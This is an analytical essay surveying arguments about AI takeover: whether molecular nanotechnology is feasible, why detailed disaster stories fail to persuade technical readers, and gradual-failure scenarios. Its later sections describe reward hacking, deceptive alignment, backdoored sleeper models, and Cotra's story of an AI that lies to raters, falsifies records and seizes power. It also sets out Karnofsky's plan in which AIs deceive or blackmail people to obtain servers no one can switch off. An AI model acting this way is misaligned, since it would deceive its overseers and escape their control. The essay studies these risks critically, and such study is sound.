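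Almost all of their published work was theoretical. One paper simulated the first step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraws. Friction doesn't hold things at this scale, so the tool must form a chemical bond with its cargo and later break it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon tended to stay attached to the tool. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they met. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe but did not feel qualified to rule out.

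Only one experimental team took part. Its leader, Moriarty, had criticised the proposals in a 2004 debate but thought them worth testing. His group started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope's tip easily loses its atomic sharpness, and the team had to move it from the diamond to a metal sample to restore it, then back again. They could not check whether they had placed an atom correctly without seeing the atoms. They moved on to silicon, where they got a tiny mechanical switch to work. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing a single carbon atom on diamond by this method.

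Moriarty told titotal that the world was a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. IBM researchers had spelled out their company's name in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had since built even a crude three-dimensional structure by moving atoms one at a time. titotal guessed that, at the current pace, Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible. The field has not obviously revived since. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) described it as still at an early stage, with a literature often dominated by older, speculative papers. Nanotechnology modelled on biology has done much better. One team used a tiny robot made of folded DNA against tumours in mice.

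### Would a superintelligence need sixty years?

In the discussion below the article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could do the job in a few years, not the rate of human research. He put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible at about 80 per cent, or 95 per cent if it could be made of any material. titotal gave the diamondoid version no more than 10 per cent. For other materials, titotal was over 95 per cent confident that something self-copying could outdo bacteria, but had no idea by how much.

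They also disagreed about the bottleneck. titotal thought the superintelligences would be held back by the speed of experiments. If people ran the laboratory, the work would go at a human pace, and an automated laboratory would itself take people and years to build. Kokotajlo thought superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them might build one in a year or two. He guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory and a 5 per cent chance that it would be diamondoid, and admitted that the first number was a wild guess.

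titotal's investigation is good evidence that clever theory does not remove the need for slow, frustrating laboratory work. It can't tell us how much faster a much more capable researcher would go, and titotal deliberately set aside an intelligence explosion for most of the analysis. But Kokotajlo's defence also changed the story. He accepted that secrecy would make the work significantly harder, and his version has a whole country working for the AIs. By then the AIs have already won a great deal by other means.

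### Does the argument need these machines?

If Drexler's machines are impossible, advocates need another way for an AI to win, and several need no new physics. *AGI Ruin* lists an AI that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and another that manipulates people as if they were machinery. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that escape their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. They also warn that AI could help attackers more than defenders in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to make, distribute and administer every dose of vaccine. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AIs could win by sheer numbers without inventing anything extraordinary.

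These alternatives still give reason to worry about losing control to AI, but not overnight. In Yudkowsky's example, nanotechnology was both the weapon and what made the AI independent of human infrastructure. An AI that runs in data centres depends on people to operate power grids, mine metals and make chips. If it can't build its own industry with molecular machines, it has to keep those people working for it or replace them with robots, and either would probably take years. People would then have more chances to notice and resist, unless they had already handed over so much to AI that they no longer wanted to.

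Yudkowsky also argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody can train an AI to build nanotechnology safely by letting it fail a million times, because that many failures would be too expensive. The argument doesn't depend on Drexler's ideas, since many hard engineering tasks are too expensive to practise that often.

### Judging the whole by its weakest example

Many readers did not separate the nanotechnology example from the argument for AI risk. titotal mentions that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, cited diamondoid bacteria as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called the idea "patently ridiculous". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, listed the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" among things that had made the subject feel unreal to him. Neither is a machine learning researcher, so their reactions show how the example sounded to educated readers in general.

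A bad example doesn't show that there is no danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a similar complaint about people who dismiss every existential risk from AI because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the main danger is the sheer power that the technology would give to anyone. But the listener's reaction is partly reasonable, because Yudkowsky chose this example thinking it was well supported. Its weakness is therefore some evidence about his judgement, as is his 2010 guess. Most people can't check a claim about the goals of a future AI system, but they can search for "diamondoid bacteria". titotal pointed out that someone who found only Yudkowsky and people quoting him would assume he had made it up.

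### From automated research to nanotechnology

Some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously now share this scepticism. JS Denain and Anson Ho work at Epoch AI, and Ho's estimates of *r* are among the main evidence that automated research could accelerate. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, written in a personal capacity, Denain and Ho (2026) discuss a prediction by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. They split the prediction into two steps. They find it quite plausible that automated research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts. But they think hardly anyone has examined the second step, which assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such technologies.

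Denain and Ho defend the kind of detailed engineering study that Drexler pioneered, and they don't say that nanotechnology is impossible. They want people to repeat such studies with explicit assumptions about AI. One might ask, for instance, how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a billion AIs that each matched the best human experts. If those AIs could build it within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, people could at least discuss which further abilities would make it possible. Denain and Ho could think of only one public study of this type, which concludes that an economy with plenty of robot labour could use solar power to double its energy system in weeks.

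Chan and colleagues mention atom-by-atom manufacturing only as a possible benefit of an intelligence explosion. They cite Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance* (2013) and do not discuss whether such manufacturing is feasible. Their section on losing control of AI, which includes human extinction as an extreme possibility, does not mention molecular machines.

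## Why detailed disaster stories lose a technical audience

Other details besides diamondoid bacteria have also put listeners off. Critics of AI takeover stories, and some people who share the worry behind them, have suggested several reasons why technical readers react badly to detailed accounts of a disaster. Some of these reasons are good grounds for doubting the stories, while others explain why people dislike them but have little to do with whether they are true.

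### Long stories and many routes

Any step in a story might not happen. Suppose a takeover story has five steps, and a reader gives each step a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so she should think the whole story is unlikely even though she finds each step likely.

Adding detail cannot make a story more probable, but people often think it does because detail makes the story easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. Their best-known example describes Linda, a bright woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same kind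 of mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

Anyone who knows this result has fair reason to distrust a vivid takeover story, as Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008. But the 17 per cent applies only to that one story. If there were five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 17 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 60 per cent.

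Real routes to disaster share steps, which lowers the total chance. Suppose all five begin with the same two steps: someone builds a very capable AI, and its goals conflict with ours. At 70 per cent each, those steps limit the total to 49 per cent, however many routes follow. If both happen, each route's remaining three steps have a 34 per cent chance of all happening, so the chance that at least one route works is 88 per cent. The overall chance of disaster is therefore about 43 per cent. If the reader then rules out one route, say because it needs Drexler's machines, the total falls only to 40 per cent. If she halves her estimate for a shared step, the total halves. The numbers are invented, but they show that an objection to nanotechnology weakens the general argument much less than an objection to the claim about goals.

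Dario Amodei, a former machine learning researcher who runs the AI company Anthropic, relies on this difference in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". He thinks the combination of intelligence, the ability to act independently, consistent pursuit of an aim, and poor human control is dangerous enough without one. He then gave several very different examples of what might go wrong. An AI might take moral ideas to an extreme, decide that it is playing a video game, or learn rebellion from the science fiction in its training data.

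Amodei also distrusts tidy stories because of his experience building AI systems. He thinks people who don't build these systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about them turn out to be wrong. He therefore rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power, though he thinks it might.

We learn little from the number of steps in a story unless we also know how broad they are. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) listed four hopes: that no such recipe exists, that a superintelligence couldn't find one, that its safeguards would keep people from learning it, and that nobody would be willing and able to use it. Any one of these would prevent the disaster, so his argument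 also depends on several claims being true together. But the claim that some recipe exists covers engineered viruses, easily built nuclear weapons and technologies nobody has thought of, so it is much more likely to be true than a claim about any particular recipe.

Adding up routes to disaster can also mislead. An advocate can always imagine another route, but a hundred routes with a one-in-a-million chance each give a total chance of only about one in ten thousand.

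### Premises that are harder to believe than the conclusion

A short argument can fail too if it starts from something the listener finds unbelievable. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón says the "sci-fi" elements in arguments and scenarios are a common reason people don't take AI risk seriously. He does take it seriously, but he thinks many people stop listening when they hear about sudden takeoffs and nanotechnology. His rule is that an argument's premises should be more plausible than its conclusion.

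The rule has a basis in probability. If a premise guarantees a conclusion, the conclusion must be at least as likely as the premise. Suppose a researcher already thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance that an AI will build molecular machines and use them to take over. Even a perfect argument that such a takeover would be a catastrophe shows only that the chance of catastrophe is at least 5 per cent, which she already believed. If an equally good argument started from a premise she thought 60 per cent likely, she would have to raise her 10 per cent estimate or become less sure of the premise.

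She is therefore right not to be persuaded by the nanotechnology story, but its weakness alone is no reason to lower her 10 per cent estimate.

Ricón tried to avoid the doubtful premises of advanced nanotechnology and recursive self-improvement. He argued that an AI with superhuman speed, memory and strategic planning could be dangerous even without them, because it could hack critical infrastructure, manipulate people or design biological weapons. Most listeners will accept that computers can be fast and have good memories, but strategic planning is a bigger assumption, and a sceptic could reasonably focus on it.

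How plausible a story seems also depends on the listener's training. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, suspected that many economists find these risks unconvincing because they have a much weaker sense than physicists and chemists of what might remain undiscovered in the physical world. He added that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics. Machine learning researchers' knowledge of training runs gives them no special insight into viruses or molecular machinery, which many of the most vivid stories depend on.

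To get round this, Nielsen asked people to forget about AI and consider whether an all-knowing oracle could give a bright teenager a recipe for destroying the world with $10,000 and a month's work. This question about physics and existing technology is separate from whether a superintelligence could find the recipe. He separated them because people often credit a superintelligence with godlike powers, which "naturally and reasonably triggers skepticism". He found that people's answers to the oracle question varied enormously, so the method makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it.

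### Too specific or too vague

Listeners can pick holes in a detailed scenario, but an advocate who doesn't give one seems to have nothing to say. Nielsen quoted an AI investor who said that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". A year later he described sceptics who thought the supposed risks sounded like "low-quality science fiction" and wanted detailed, plausible scenarios before they would take them seriously.

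Nielsen accepted that asking for detail is reasonable. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they gave him details rather than an intuition. They told him which materials would be fissionable, how a runaway reaction could lead to an explosion, what this had to do with German trade policy, and what American institutions should do.

He gave three reasons why nobody can easily do the same for superintelligence, which he called persuasion paradoxes:

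- The most convincing case for a risk of extinction would be a working recipe for it, which nobody should publish.
- A strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, so the prediction would not come true.
- A method that people can already describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

The first paradox is a good reason to be vague about pathogens, but not about how an AI would get out of a company's computers or why its operators wouldn't notice. Security researchers often discuss such things in public. The second paradox makes it hard to judge warnings by their results, because when a disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have prevented it or it may never have been likely.

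The third explains why any particular story is likely to get the method wrong. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But that confidence rests on many thousands of games between strong and weak players, and nobody has a comparable record of contests with a superintelligence. Davis's example of elephants and mice also suggests that being cleverer doesn't always decide the matter. So a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that the contest would be so one-sided, even if it makes little sense to ask for the winning moves.

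Nielsen thought these paradoxes make it hard for either side to argue well, and that people therefore fall back on "vibe and tribe". Someone who says everything will be fine also has to explain how, and a detailed account of humanity safely handling superintelligence is a long chain of steps too.

Amodei's 2026 essay is much more specific about what the AI can do than about how a disaster would unfold. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking about ten times faster than everyone else, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Machine learning researchers can at least argue with his specific claims about the AI's abilities, speed and number of copies. But he is asking them to accept that the capability many sceptics doubt most will arrive soon.

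### Prophecy and film

Readers don't have to examine the steps of a disaster story to notice that it sounds like a sermon or a film. In a 2025 talk, Nielsen quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's remark that worry about AI and extinction "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". The resemblance doesn't show that the worry is wrong. It matters only because dramatic stories spread whether or not they are true, so a large number of people repeating one is weak evidence for it.

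Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for this kind of language in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which they selected from 233 results in two large databases. They found bold predictions, dramatic words such as "apocalyptic", and an "at times, quasi-messianic" conviction that a singularity was coming. They also thought that numerical estimates of the chance of disaster made guesswork seem objective. A 70 per cent estimate for each step of a takeover deserves the same suspicion.

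Their best complaint is that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data and political conditions. This is a fair reason for doubt, and it resembles the argument about bottlenecks that Chollet and others made. Their complaint that many of the papers discuss consciousness is less relevant to the takeover story, which doesn't require a conscious machine.

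Bareis and colleagues judged the texts without asking readers how they reacted. Marius Hobbhahn's conversations with academics, and the ratings of AI risk essays that Vael Gates and Collin Burns collected from machine learning researchers, are more direct evidence of readers' reactions. Their review found that computer scientists and engineers wrote most of the papers, which complicates the idea that technical people dislike this kind of writing. It also left out the blogs and books in which the overnight story mostly circulated.

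Science fiction doesn't generally put technical people off. Grba, who is otherwise scathing about the genre's influence, notes that it has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers and that some college courses use it to introduce AI and computer science. He worries that the computing world likes it too much. A researcher who grew up on these stories may be quicker to reject one presented as science because she recognises the plot.

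Amodei has twice advised people to avoid a "sci-fi" style. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that an excessively "sci-fi" tone made people take hopeful visions of the future, with their uploaded minds and space exploration, less seriously. He thought this happened whether or not the technology was possible, because the tone brought in assumptions about what sort of future people should want. But he filled his own essay with detail because he thought a concrete vision does more for discussion than a heavily hedged one. Many technical readers who dislike takeover stories may well also object to the tone rather than the detail.

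In the 2026 essay he applied the advice to warnings. It seemed to him that some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He blamed them for a political backlash. That claim is hard to check, because the money to be made from AI and competition between countries could also explain why politicians lost interest in the risks.

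Amodei didn't entirely follow his own advice. He opened the essay with a scene from the film *Contact* and named the section about AI acting on its own after the computer's refusal in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, still called it a must-read, though more for the remedies than the warnings. The film references evidently didn't put Kahn off, but he is *Fortune*'s AI editor and already knew who Amodei was.

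### Nothing to work on

A machine learning researcher who accepts the story of an overnight takeoff still has no practical work to do. She has no system to test, no measure of progress, and no way to learn from a failed experiment, because in the story the first real failure leaves no chance to try again. Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars appeals to the same feeling that there is nothing to work on. Some academics also worry that studying the subject would hurt their careers.

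A lack of well-defined problems is a fair reason for a researcher to choose another project, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger. Nobody had a research programme for preventing nuclear accidents before there were reactors. The lack may also be partly a result of researchers avoiding the subject.

Nielsen thought people learn much faster from concrete problems. He contrasted the "abstract philosophizing" common in early work on superintelligence with work on making real chatbots behave better, where researchers can quickly see whether a method works. His example of bad behavior was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that people easily got to say terrible things. Later chatbots are much harder to misuse in this way because researchers trained them to avoid it.

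But Nielsen also thought this work hastens the danger, because well-behaved chatbots attract customers and investors, and people can later remove the safeguards. If he is right, a research problem that is easy to start on may do little to reduce the risk that motivated it, and could increase it. He was torn about whether people should do such work at all.

### When stories help

Advocates of storytelling reply that people can't take a danger seriously if they can't picture it. A story can also expose a gap in an argument. Someone who says only that AI might take over can skip the question of why the operators don't switch it off, but someone telling the story has to answer it.

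Nielsen used a scenario this way in his 2025 talk. It starts with a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to help with a biological weapon. He raised the objections a sceptic would make, that developers will train the AI to refuse, that the weapon may be biologically impossible, and that the information is already on the internet. He answered each one, and said the best objection was that governments and other institutions would find ways to prevent the attack. He used the scenario to show how the arguments go, and didn't expect it to convince anyone. His approach is closer to how engineers look for faults in a design than to how novelists work.

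Fiction has sometimes led people to ask a technical question. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his most senior general whether such a break-in could really happen, and the general replied that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 he signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film's other threat, a computer that can't tell a game from a real war, did not lead to a directive. Reagan had asked about the part of the plot that experts could check, and their answer mattered more than the film did.

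A detailed disaster story can also persuade scientists when it concerns their own field. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. As Nielsen recounted, many of them then warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people and other species might fail to recognise the bacteria, which could spread unchecked and cause mass extinction. These biologists publicly gave up the work. The scenario was dramatic, but they could check its premises against what they already knew, and they knew exactly which experiments to stop.

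## Gradual failure stories set in deep learning

Biologists could judge the warning about mirror bacteria because it concerned organisms and experiments they already understood. From 2016 onwards, several people who worried about AI tried to offer machine learning researchers similar warnings, based on the methods those researchers used every day. Some of these warnings left out catastrophe, while others described one in which people lose control over years to systems they have chosen to use.

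### Accidents without a catastrophe

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues noted that much of the public discussion of AI accidents had concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. They left these scenarios out because they thought people could discuss accidents productively without them, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They didn't call the scenarios impossible, and they expected the underlying problems to matter more as AI became more capable.

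"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its main example. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. Researchers call this second kind of failure *reward hacking*, scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The robot should also treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but it can't ask someone about every object. While learning to mop, it may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that are safe in an office may also be dangerous in a factory.

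A researcher could start work on any of these problems immediately. To protect the vase, a designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but a robot that minimises change will also stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could also penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard mathematical measure of how precisely it can control its environment. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, and the penalty might lead the robot to break the vase to remove the option of breaking it.

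The robot that stops everyone else from changing anything is a small version of Yudkowsky's badly specified superintelligence. A reader can work on this problem for years without making that connection, because Amodei and colleagues kept only his claim about goals and did not discuss speed, a single leader or a means of takeover.

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't describe how AI might cause extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Someone who expected an overnight takeover could sign it, and so could someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. This made signatures easier to collect, but we can't tell from a signature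 which story, if any, had persuaded the signer.

### Losing control to good results

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents, returned to the subject of catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought AI would probably not fail in the stereotyped way, with a malicious system surprising its creators and quickly gaining a decisive advantage. The failure he described instead has two parts.

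In the first part, AI gets better at whatever people can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts how Bob will react, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick score to learn from. Organisations already favour goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning widens the gap between progress on those goals and progress on others because it can try vastly more strategies. Christiano expected police forces to become very good at reducing reported crime, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors who wanted to improve the world would be surrounded by advisers skilled at convincing them that they had succeeded.

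At first people notice these problems and fix them with better measures and rules against manipulation. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to understand, so they hand the repairs to AI systems, which also learn from measurable results. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People really do get richer for a while, and what is happening looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

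The AI researcher Andrew Critch told an economic version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), written mainly for other AI researchers. In it, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Slower companies have to follow. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and because human banks can't keep up, they use digital currencies that regulators can't trace. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines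 don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retold the story twice with the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the other, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules attract the companies and other countries relax their own. He compared the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert one person. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would achieve little while competition rewards others for taking its place.

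The ending is the hardest part of Critch's story to believe. If a company's software does what its owners want, the owners have no reason to let it use up the air they breathe. Critch's brief answer was that the companies' true objectives are huge, opaque sets of numbers that developers tuned for productivity early on. The story therefore depends on a claim about what AI systems learn in training, as well as on competition.

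Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence through present trends and incentives, without an openly hostile AI or any single transformative advance. In their scenario, AI replaces workers in the economy and then the people who make the decisions. Large amounts of AI-generated material change culture and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. Governments run largely by AI become more efficient but leave citizens with little say. As institutions come to need people less, they gradually stop serving them, and eventually nobody can reverse the process.

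This account places much of the problem outside machine learning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent or defining event. It traces one path in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live, and concludes that much of the prevention would have to come from how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. An economist or a legislator could work on that, but a researcher who trains neural networks would find less to do than in the story of the cleaning robot.

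### Losing control in training

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes how training could produce systems that seek influence. Training tries an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. If people then choose the systems that seem most trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence.

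Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, whereas its designers intended one specific goal. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and less likely that it would appear almost every time if people worked hard to prevent it.

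In Christiano's story, these systems make themselves useful for years. Some fail visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once, and systems that seek influence then gain more from a collapse than from cooperating. Christiano expected the collapse to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one failure setting off others. It could also be quiet, with generals giving an order and finding that nobody carries it out. The collapse may be sudden, even though society's dependence on AI grows over years.

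Christiano didn't think this worry required a detailed account of how people train neural networks. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann set out to provide one in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, later published. They complained that most earlier writing relied on abstract ideas from classical AI, and that the pieces about deep learning were very informal and hardly engaged with its literature. They assumed that developers would build human-level AI the way they built chatbots at the time, by training a large network on huge amounts of data, then having people rate its outputs and adjusting it to produce the kind that gets high ratings.

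Ngo and colleagues began with reward hacking that had already happened. In one experiment, people rated a simulated robot that was learning to grab a ball with a claw. The robot learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing. Ngo and colleagues argued that a system which knew how its developers trained it and what they checked could limit its cheating to times when it expected to get away with it. Punishing the cheating that people catch might then teach it to cheat more subtly. Something similar happened even with very simple programs in a 2001 experiment, when digital organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were testing them and to resume it afterwards.

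To test whether models have the necessary knowledge, Ngo and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 difficult questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. It answered 85 per cent correctly. The paper acknowledges that this showed the model could supply the information when asked, not that it would use it unprompted.

The next step is that training can reward goals by accident. Researchers trained an agent to open boxes in a game where each box needed a key. During training there were always more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Ngo and colleagues thought that more capable systems might similarly learn to value money or other resources, because so many tasks reward acquiring them.

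A system with a long-term goal of its own would then have reason to behave well during training, because people would be more likely to put it to use and further training would be less likely to change its goal. Behaving well for these reasons is usually called *deceptive alignment*. In the experiment that provides the best evidence Ngo and colleagues cited, researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly in use, with the date as the signal to switch. The bad behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models, but the experiment is no evidence that ordinary training would produce such hidden behaviour.

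Ngo and colleagues kept the intelligence explosion in their account of AI risk. They wrote that once AI systems automate the building of better AI, the process could quickly produce superhuman systems that seek power on a large scale. They did not claim to know how such systems would take over, because they thought the details were inherently very hard to predict.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, used almost the same training method in a complete story. An imaginary company, Magma, is racing to build the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious safety precautions. It trains a model called Alex on tasks that range from writing software to writing novels, using human ratings as the reward. Alex learns to seem safe at all times and to lie when lying earns a better rating, which sometimes happens because the raters make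 predictable mistakes.

Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. People still rate the results, but they understand less and less about how the copies achieve them. In the laboratory, Alex could raise its rating only by doing well or by fooling the raters. Now it can also falsify records, threaten the raters or get direct control of the rewards. Eventually, whatever Alex wants, its best strategy is to seize power and stop people from taking it back. Magma would probably punish any early attempt it caught, and Cotra thought this would teach Alex to be more patient.

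### Winning by numbers

Christiano only sketched how AI systems would defeat people who fought back. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) is entirely about this. He asked readers to assume that AI systems were, "for some weird reason", trying to overthrow humanity together, and considered whether they would succeed if they were only as capable as people.

Karnofsky's argument depends on models costing much more to train than to run. Using cost estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculated that a company with enough computing power to train the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could also find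 ways to run on less computing power.

Karnofsky described a plan that these systems could follow without superintelligence or molecular machines. He expected them to behave well at first, while companies put more and more of them to work. They would then need computers that nobody could switch off. They could pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or pretend to do their jobs while using a company's own machines for something else. From a protected base, they could recruit more people, build or take over weapons, and attack once strong enough.

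The plan requires huge numbers of AI systems, many of them belonging to rival companies and governments, to cooperate with one another against everyone else. Karnofsky said that if they did, dividing the AIs among many owners would not protect people, because what mattered would be the total number of AIs and their resources. He didn't show that they would cooperate. He openly compared his subject to science fiction, describing it as the *Terminator* films without the time travel or the human victory.

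### Gradual and familiar are different things

A story can be gradual without being about deep learning, or about deep learning without being gradual, though people often speak of these texts as a single, more realistic kind of story. The table sorts them by how quickly people lose control and by how much of the story researchers would recognise from their own work. It includes *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, and *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen.

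| | Built on known training methods | Little about training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Christiano's two-part story | Critch's automated companies; *Gradual Disempowerment*; Karnofsky's argument from numbers |
| Fast | Cotra's story of Alex; Gwern's short story; *AI 2027* | The overnight takeover; Critch's accidental war |

Some of these placements are debatable. Ngo and colleagues belong in the left-hand column but could go in either row, because they expected progress to speed up once AI does AI research but gave no timetable. Christiano is also in the left-hand column because the second part of his story depends on what training selects, though he didn't go into the details.

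Gwern's story describes a fast takeover much like the classic one, but it ties the steps to real machine learning papers. It is the hardest case for the view that slowness makes the difference in how researchers receive these stories. A researcher could recognise the technology and still find the plot absurd.

Cotra's Alex also takes over quickly, because Cotra chose a faster takeoff than she expected. Once Magma puts Alex to work, decades of innovation happen in months, and within a few years the world has atomically precise manufacturing, the technology that Drexler proposed. Cotra expected slower progress, with many specialised models that keep learning while people use them. She chose the fast version partly because it was easier to explain. She had also met a few machine learning researchers who thought this kind of development much more likely than she did, but thought the resulting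 models much less likely to seek power. With those researchers, she didn't need to defend a fast takeoff and could concentrate on the training.

Critch told fast stories as well as slow ones, including a war that starts when an automatic system for detecting nuclear attacks malfunctions. He thought some computer scientists would find the fast stories easier to think about, because machines take more of the steps in them and researchers can specify what machines do in technical terms.

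In another of Critch's stories, which takes about two years, trading programs make deals with companies, build free houses to keep people happy, and then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more a day, so one could become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. Critch noted that grey goo was essentially an even faster version with microscopic factories. Someone who accepts the slow story about competing companies has therefore accepted much of the reasoning behind the fast one, and may object only to the speed and the size of the factories.

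A researcher who prefers one of these texts to the overnight story may like its pace, its familiar methods, or something else, such as the author's reputation. Researchers' ratings can't distinguish these reasons unless the texts being compared differ in only one respect.

### Would people put it right?

One objection to these stories is that slow trouble gives people time to notice and respond. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection in most detail. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts include feedback loops that make things worse, but none in which harm provokes people to organise and resist. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe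 without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

The objection works better against some stories than others. Christiano expected popular movements for reform and some states that "really put on the brakes", but thought they would fail because the movements would be badly aimed and the states would fall behind their rivals. In the third version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to close the automated companies, but the governments find they can't without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Christiano and Critch both mostly assume that competition would defeat the resistance. Resistance sometimes succeeds, as when the biologists gave up work on mirror bacteria, though nobody's income or army depended on the bacteria.

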